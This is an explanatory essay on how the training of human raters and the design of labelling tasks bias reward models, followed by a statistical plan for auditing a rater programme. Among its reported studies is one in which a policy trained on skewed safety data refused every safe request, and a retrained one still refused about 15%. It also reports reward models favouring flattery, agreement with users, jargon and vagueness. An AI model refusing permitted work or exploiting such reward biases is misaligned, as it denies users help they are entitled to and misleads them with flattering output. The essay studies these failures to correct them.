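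*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some raters who ranked replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline. The number would not have helped users in other regions. Such a shortcut is hard to notice because, to an American rater, a hotline number is a sensible sign of a caring reply. The paper doesn't report that a trained model learned the shortcut, so the example shows a shortcut among raters but not its transfer to a model.

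Another problem in the same project did reach the trained model. Raters sampled four replies to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. They knew OpenAI's policies, had labelled similar prompts for months, and had detailed scoring guidelines. The instructions called for varied replies but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad reply, and only a third of the safe prompts included one.

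The data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers, and the first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the test set.

Mu and colleagues then replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal and trained again. The new model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of safe requests in a human evaluation, compared with 2% for a model trained without the safety data.

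This is stronger evidence than the hotline example because the researchers changed the data and the model's behaviour changed with it. It also shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson even when raters score every reply correctly. The gap in the instructions affected which replies the raters collected, so a perfect score on gold items would not have revealed the gap.

OpenAI's remedy in both projects was to add a second source of reward. In the version by Mu and colleagues, a language model checks each reply for simple features, such as whether it refuses or sounds judgmental. The total reward is

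reward model's score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

In the earlier example, a weight of −0.405 on the cue would cancel the false reward. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model that favoured refusals, a medium-sized policy refused safe requests about 16 percentage points less often. The method works only for cues the developer knows about and can describe clearly. For GPT-4, OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where it conflicted with the rules.

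### A different screen produces a different classifier

These cases come from developers' explanations of what went wrong, which often involve several causes at once. *Annotation Sensitivity* is the best source of experimental evidence on how the design of a rating task affects a trained model. In it, Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples, and then labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

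The layouts differed in whether people answered the hate speech and offensive language questions on one screen, on two screens in either order, or by finishing one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet. People labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions shared a screen, and 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech first. For offensive language, the share ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across layouts.

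Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, using a small language model called BERT. On a test set that combined all five layouts, accuracy ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech, and no layout was clearly best. The classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets.

The classifiers differed less between layouts than the people did, at least on hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the most common human labels for each tweet scored between 0.48 and 0.60 across layouts, and the classifiers' predictions scored between 0.75 and 0.84. Training apparently removed much of the random disagreement but kept part of the layout's effect, roughly as we would expect from the Bradley–Terry example.

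The effect on accuracy was modest. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, so they hadn't simply learned to reproduce each layout's peculiarities. The experiment shows that task design can affect a trained classifier, but it didn't test the effect of worked examples, because everyone had the same tutorial. It also didn't involve a reward model or a policy.

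### Biases that reward models add

A strange preference in a reward model doesn't always come from its raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models tend to favour: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people.

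A strong reward model tended to favour answers with an exaggerated feature, while people slightly disfavoured them. On average, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's labels and −0.12 with people's labels. Across the five features, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, ranging from about 15% for list formatting to over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

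These participants had not labeled the reward models' training data, and they judged artificially altered answers. The original raters may have had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues found weaker forms of some of the biases in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers used list formatting, the raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers therefore suggest that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their data.

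Part of this exaggeration may come from how the researchers counted preferences. If a jargon-heavy answer wins 54.4% of the time and nothing else differs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives jargon a reward of only 0.18. But a reward model that had learned exactly this value would score the jargon-heavy answer higher in every otherwise equal pair, so counting which answer scored higher makes a slight human preference look unanimous. This can't explain why people on average leaned the opposite way from the reward models, so part of the difference probably came from the models themselves.

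The format of the question can also bias the reward model. In an experiment in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), GPT-4 stood in for the raters and chose between its own answers and those of the weaker GPT-3.5. The reward model correctly learned to score GPT-4's answers higher when each question offered two answers, but it learned to score GPT-3.5's higher when each question offered four.

The standard method assumes that adding more options doesn't change how people choose between any two. That assumption can fail when some options are nearly identical. If two of the four answers are almost the same good answer, they split the votes, and each looks less popular than it would alone. The reward model can then score both too low, even if the raters choose sensibly every time. Ziegler and colleagues also used four options, though nobody has shown that this contributed to the copying.

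Reward models can fail on unfamiliar text too. Bai and colleagues found that theirs scored a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections well above an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from models, so the unfamiliar style may explain the mistake. But crowdworkers on the same project often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, so their choices may also have trained the reward model to favour answers that looked well informed.

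Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected biases without new raters by adding training pairs in which a rejected answer had been rewritten to contain one of the unwanted features. This reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and for agreement with the user, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did.

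A developer who finds a bias in a reward model should therefore check the original labels before retraining the raters. If raters chose the response with the cue no more often than chance when quality was equal, new onboarding is unlikely to help.

### No study follows onboarding through to a trained language model

No published study appears to have randomly assigned raters of language models to different onboarding and measured the effects on a trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues trained both a reward model and a policy, but used only one version of the onboarding. Kern and colleagues used random assignment, but followed the effects only as far as a classifier. The experiment with routes on a grid came closest in design. It randomly assigned people to different training and tested the driving that resulted from their choices, but it used a simple game and very small groups.

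To fill the gap, researchers would give two groups of new raters different worked examples, have both groups compare the same outputs, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. They would then use each reward model to train a policy from the same starting model, and count how often each policy produced the cue. People who had seen neither set of examples would need to judge the quality of the policies' outputs, because raters from either group might reward their own shortcut.

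Cost is probably one reason nobody has done this. An experiment would need several policies per group to distinguish the effect of the examples from chance differences between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, found that raters preferred a Reddit summariser trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000, which they attributed to noise. They also noted that repeating runs with human raters was expensive.

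The effect's size is hard to estimate without such an experiment. The worked example, in which a shortcut used by one rater in five becomes a habit in 94% of outputs, assumes that quality is unrelated to the cue, that nobody corrects the reward, and that training reaches its optimum. Developers now often combine human preferences with rubrics, model judges and automatic checks, any of which could cancel a false reward or add to it.

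## How a rater training programme could be audited

A developer can test much of the process from onboarding to reward model in its own programme. It makes sense to start with document checks, which take little effort, and then run experiments.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the training materials | Changes in what the developer taught | Whether the changes affected anyone |
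| Check the examples for cues | Shortcuts that raters could learn | Whether raters learned them |
| Randomly assign raters to different onboarding | Differences that onboarding caused | Habits that every version produces equally |
| Test raters on matched pairs | Reliance on a chosen cue | Reliance on cues nobody thought to test |
| Repeat the test weeks later | Habits that last | Why they last, if raters kept working in between |
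| Train a reward model on each group's labels | Habits that affect rewards | How far a policy will exploit them |

### Keep every version of the training

The archive should hold the instructions, worked examples, practice items, feedback and tests, with the dates each version was in use. It should also include rulings from chat rooms and calls, because an answer given in a chat room like the one OpenAI's summarisation raters used could change later labels as much as an edit to the rubric. For each label, the developer should record the rater, the time, the screen layout and the version of the training the rater received.

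An audit is easier if the training materials are ordinary files from the start. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq* (2020) describes software that stores instructions as a formatted text document, and tutorials and exams as structured lists of multiple-choice questions, so anyone can compare two versions line by line.

An archive lets the developer compare labels from before and after a change, but other things may have changed in the same week. If raters start choosing more long answers after a new worked example appears, the cause may be the example, or it may be a new model that writes better long answers. Archives also don't capture what raters tell one another in private.

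### Look for shortcuts in the examples

Next, an analyst lists the cues a rater could notice quickly, such as length, bullet points, hedging and copied text, and counts how often each one coincides with the approved answer. A simple way to find the worst problems is to write a program that always picks the longer answer, or the one with bullet points, and give it the qualifying test. If the program passes, a rater could also pass by using the same shortcut.

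Small sets of examples often contain such patterns by accident. Even if length has nothing to do with quality, there is about a 4% chance that either the longer or the shorter answer wins at least 15 of 20 pairs. If the analyst checks ten unrelated cues, the chance that at least one is this lopsided rises to about 34%.

These patterns matter even if they arose by chance, because raters can learn from an accidental pattern as easily as from a deliberate one. The developer should swap pairs in and out until no cue predicts the approved answer much better than it would in production. A developer who rotates examples from a larger pool needs to repeat the check on the samples that raters see.

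Analysts will miss cues they didn't think to list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find more of them. The software converts each answer in a pair into numbers that represent its content, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these differences down into 32 recurring features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words.

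The method finds these features without any labels, so a developer can use it before paying raters. Movva and colleagues applied it to PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. Answers in PRISM often differed in whether the model engaged with a topic, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. This is probably because PRISM's answers came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values.

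A few dozen worked examples are probably too few to train the autoencoder. A developer could instead train it on production pairs and then look for the same features in the examples.

### Assign raters at random and count everyone

To find out whether the examples change raters' judgment, the developer needs to assign new raters to groups at random. One group could get the current examples, another a balanced set, and a third only the written instructions. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the pattern in the current examples. The third group shows which habits raters have without any examples. The groups need separate chat rooms so that raters don't teach members of other groups what they have learned.

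The analysis must include everyone assigned to each group, even those who fail the qualifying test. Suppose half of all applicants choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the other half do so 40% of the time, and training does not change either rate. In the group trained with lopsided examples, 90% of the 70% choosers pass the test, but only 30% of the 40% choosers do. In the group trained with balanced examples, both kinds of applicant pass equally often.

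| Who the developer counts | Lopsided examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who pass | Choose the longer answer 62.5% of the time | 55% |
| Everyone assigned | 55% | 55% |

The 7.5-point gap in the first row comes entirely from selection. It still matters because only qualified raters produce the labels. The developer should therefore report both the second row, which shows how training changed the raters, and the first, which shows how training and selection together changed the data.

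Developers should therefore pay people to finish the experiment whether or not they qualify. Even a few dropouts can obscure the result. If 10% of a group leave and the rest choose the longer answer 55% of the time, the rate for the whole group could be from 49.5% to 59.5%, depending on what the people who left would have chosen.

### Test one cue at a time

Everyone then judges matched pairs of answers that differ in only one cue, such as a good answer and a padded copy of it. People outside the experiment should confirm that the padding adds nothing. The padded answer should appear equally often on each side of the screen, and the pairs should be scattered among ordinary ones so that raters don't notice the test.

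A rater who ignores length should choose the padded answer about half the time, but a rater who clicks at random will too. The test therefore also needs pairs that differ in quality.

The number of labels needed depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. For two groups that choose the padded answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of independent labels per group:

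n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish 50% from 55%, the developer needs

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560 labels per group.

Labels from the same person aren't independent, since someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each rater gives m labels, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many labels as if they were all independent. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the developer needs about 5,400 labels from 108 raters in each group.

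Asking each rater for more labels helps only up to a point:

| Labels per rater | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 227 | 2,270 |
| 50 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 86 | 17,200 |

The developer needs at least 78 raters per group, however many labels each rater gives. The number needed also depends on the assumed correlation, which a pilot study can estimate. If the correlation were 0.10, the developer would need 185 raters giving 50 labels each.

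Three groups of 108 raters would produce 16,200 labels. A large project could afford that, since HelpSteer3-Preference collected more than seven times as many. A smaller developer could settle for detecting a ten-point difference, which takes only 27 raters per group. By the same calculation, the experiment that taught people to compare van routes, with ten people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

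These numbers apply to one comparison between two groups on one cue. A developer that tests many cues will get some false alarms, so it should name the most important cue in advance and treat results on the others as leads to follow up. It should also draw each rater's pairs from a large pool, because if everyone judges the same 50 pairs, a few odd ones could produce the result.

### Estimate how much each cue counts

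An auditor can convert the share of raters who choose an answer into a cue weight. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 62% of the time. The weight on that difference in length is ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. If they choose the more accurate of two equally long answers 73% of the time, the weight on that difference in accuracy is ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99.

When a longer answer is less accurate, the weights predict that raters will choose it 38% of the time. If they actually choose it 50% of the time, the effects of length and accuracy don't simply add together. Perhaps raters check facts less carefully when an answer is long. A developer would miss this without pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate.

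Ordinary production pairs differ in many ways at once, so analysts use logistic regression to estimate all the weights together. The software searches for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. To measure the effect of onboarding, the analyst adds a term for the training group:

z = a + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + g × T × d₁

d₁ is the difference in length, d₂ is the difference in accuracy, and the same logistic function as before converts z to a probability. T is 1 for raters who had the current examples and 0 for those who had the balanced ones. Any preference for the answer shown first is included in a. The weight on length is w₁ in the balanced group and w₁ + g in the current-examples group, so g is the effect of the current examples on that weight. If w₁ is 0.1 and g is 0.3, an answer that is one unit longer wins 52% of the time in the balanced group and 60% in the current-examples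 group.

Random assignment lets the developer interpret g as an effect of onboarding. The other weights can still be misleading if the regression leaves out something that rises with a cue, as coverage often does with length.

An average weight can also hide disagreement among raters. Movva and colleagues let the weights vary by rater in Community Alignment. On average, raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided raters nearly as much. Onboarding could leave an average unchanged while pushing some raters towards a cue and others away from it, so the developer should compare the spread of weights as well as the averages.

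### Separate strict raters from poor answers

When raters give scores or pass/fail labels, a low average can mean that the raters are strict or that the answers are poor. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, can tell these apart. For a pass/fail label, it has the form

ln(chance of passing / chance of failing) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion

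Take an answer with a quality of 1:

| Criterion | Lenient rater (severity 0) | Strict rater (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 73% pass | 50% pass |
| Hard (difficulty 1) | 50% pass | 27% pass |

A pass rate of 50% could come from a strict rater applying an easy criterion or a lenient one applying a hard criterion. If each rater used only one criterion, nobody could tell which. Several raters therefore have to judge some of the same answers on the same criteria, so that the software can estimate each rater's severity by comparing their judgments. For scales with more than two levels, the model adds a threshold for each step up the scale.

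In an audit, the developer would compare the average severity of raters in each randomly assigned group to find out whether a practice set full of excellent answers has made raters stricter.

The model measures severity only relative to other raters. If everyone becomes stricter over six months, its estimates may wrongly show that the answers have got worse. To prevent this, the developer can include old answers and fix their quality at the earlier estimates. The model also gives each rater a single severity for every kind of answer, so it will fit poorly for someone who is harsh only on short answers. An analyst can look for such raters or add a term for severity towards short answers.

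Direct comparisons don't need this correction, because severity affects both answers equally and cancels out.

### Check again after several weeks

The last of the four tests for a lasting heuristic takes place a few weeks after the developer withdraws the examples and feedback. The developer gives each group a mixture of old and new matched pairs. The old pairs show how consistent raters are, and the new ones guard against raters remembering their answers. If 15% of raters drop out, the developer has to start with 128 per group to end up with 108.

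What raters do while waiting for the retest affects its result. If all the groups go into production and get the same gold items, those items may erase the difference between the groups, or everyone may learn the same shortcut from them. Ideally, some raters from each group would do no rating until the retest.

Standards can also drift during production. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, analysed the work of three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students had trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first production batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The overall figure of 0.76 would normally count as excellent, so reporting it alone would have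 hidden the decline.

Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Working speed made no difference. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time are in a similar state and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also note that the later batches coincided with university deadlines, which may have spread the work over more days.

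This evidence is correlational. The later batches had both longer gaps and lower agreement, so fatigue or changing standards could explain part of the pattern. The students also reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer as the project went on, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot, but the mix of tweets also affects run length. With the finished dataset's proportions of positive, negative and neutral tweets, a careful person labelling them in random order would average runs of about 1.6. A developer who monitors runs should compare their average length with the average expected from each batch's mix.

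Agreement between raters can't reveal drift that they all share. A better check is to build a large bank of reference pairs and slip a few into every batch, without giving raters feedback on them. Each rater should see each pair only once. If raters choose the padded answer in 52% of reference pairs in March and 60% in June, their standards have probably shifted, even if they agree with one another as much as before.

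### Change the task as well as repeating it

A result that stays the same when repeated may still depend on how the developer asks the question. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models repeat a labelling task unchanged and found a median agreement of 0.91. When the researchers changed the design, for example by asking for a confidence score or showing several tweets at once, median agreement fell to 0.76.

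In a re-analysis of 44,900 human ratings from the experiment with five screen layouts, each layout's share of tweets labelled offensive typically differed from the average by 3.3 percentage points, and its share labelled hate speech by 2.7. The total variance was 13 to 15 times what the number of tweets alone would suggest, so the real margin of error was almost four times as wide. Different people used each layout, so some of this variation may come from the people rather than the layouts.

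Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items. In an onboarding experiment, half of each group could judge pairs on one screen and half on another. An auditor could then estimate the average effect of onboarding from the same raters. Detecting a difference in that effect between screens takes about four times as many raters as detecting an average effect of the same size.

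Tests on people can't replace tests on model judges. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points.

### Compare the reward models

To see whether a habit affects rewards, the developer trains a separate reward model on each group's labels for the same ordinary pairs. The models should have the same starting point and the same amount of data. The developer then scores new matched pairs with each model and compares the average reward each gives for the cue.

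Reward models can differ by chance, so the developer should train several per group. It should also split one group's raters at random and train models on each half. A difference between groups means little if it is no larger than the difference between the halves.

A small number of labels can change a reward model considerably. Movva and colleagues studied votes from LMArena, a website where the public compares AI answers, and found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the winning answers contained unsafe material. When they reversed the 1,000 labels where this pattern was strongest and trained a small reward model, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other skills stayed about the same.

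They chose labels they expected to matter, whereas a habit learned in onboarding would probably affect many labels slightly. A small experiment might therefore find no difference between reward models even if the raters differ. OpenAI's summarisation project released about 12 times as many labels as each group would provide in the matched-pair test. It is best to compare reward models only after the cheaper tests have found a habit worth tracing.

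### Find criteria nobody thought to test

Other methods start from the labels and infer criteria that would explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) produces a short list of principles, or "constitution". A language model looks at each pair and its label and suggests reasons for the choice. The software groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the labels. It discards those that don't help predict them and ranks the rest.

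To check the method, Findeis and colleagues reversed human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the answer people had rejected was labelled "better". Without a list of principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a list drawn from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on new pairs. The method can therefore recover preferences that the model wouldn't assume by itself, though it left a third of the choices unexplained.

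Findeis and colleagues then looked for possible biases in three datasets. For each description, the table shows how often raters chose the answer that fitted it better, counting only the pairs where the description applied.

| Description | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| Uses a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| Stays neutral instead of informing | Too few pairs | 41% | 58% |

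A language model classified the answers under these descriptions, so the first row doesn't prove that people liked padding. An answer the model labelled too long might have contained something useful.

Movva and colleagues used features from their autoencoder to look for what raters preferred in seven datasets, controlling for length. The features predicted raters' choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that offers no explanation scored 0.766. In Community Alignment, some raters wrote explanations of their choices. At least one of the features found in a pair matched the rater's explanation 60% of the time, but features that didn't apply to the pair also matched 33% of the time, so some matches are probably coincidence.

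The results need careful reading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that raters didn't care about the environment. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results provide little evidence of how much raters value accuracy.

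Both methods show which features the labels reward, but not whether onboarding taught raters to prefer them. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists might explain the same choices equally well. Movva and colleagues can't be sure that the features they found influenced raters, but note that a reward model can learn a feature that didn't. In an audit, the developer could run either method separately on the labels from each randomly assigned group. A criterion that appears in only one group's labels could then be tested with a new set of matched pairs.

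### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't check a training programme unless they know what it contains. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a questionnaire for people who build datasets. It has them report the precise instructions they gave raters, how they chose the wording and checked that it was clear, and how communication with raters affected the labels. It also covers who the raters were, how the developers defined quality, and whether changing definitions could make the labels less useful.

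The questionnaire doesn't mention worked examples, practice feedback or earlier versions of the instructions, so a developer could answer every question and still leave out most of its onboarding. The answers would be more useful if developers also reported how many people failed each test and how often common cues predicted the approved answer.

Few companies disclose much about how they obtain their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers also made some indicators stricter and replaced many others. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

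One indicator concerns the instructions for a company's five largest sources of human-generated data. It belongs to a group of 12 about how companies acquire data, on which the average score was 31%. IBM earned all 12 points, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. A company may earn the point for instructions without publishing them, because Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to companies that clearly explained that a contract prevented disclosure.

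The law requires little public disclosure of rater training. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must document their labelling procedures where relevant, and developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and how they curated it. This documentation is for regulators, and the Act doesn't specifically mention worked examples or feedback to raters. AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that includes the types of labels, but it doesn't require them to publish the labelling instructions.

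Developers have some good reasons to keep rater training materials secret. Examples may contain users' private conversations, and detailed safety rubrics could help people find requests that a model will wrongly accept. But these reasons don't apply equally to all the materials, so a company could publish its instructions on tone and length, describe its safety examples in general terms, and let an independent auditor read the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

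Live gold items need to stay secret. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time but has seen the answers to half of the gold items. The rater will score 85% on them and pass an 80% threshold without having improved at the work. The developer can publish gold items after retiring them, provided it doesn't reuse them and they resemble the current ones. An auditor with access to both sets could check the resemblance.

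A developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of its archive, which is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters a file, the code no longer matches. An auditor who receives the archive a year later can then confirm that nobody has edited it since the fingerprint was published, but not that it was complete at that point.
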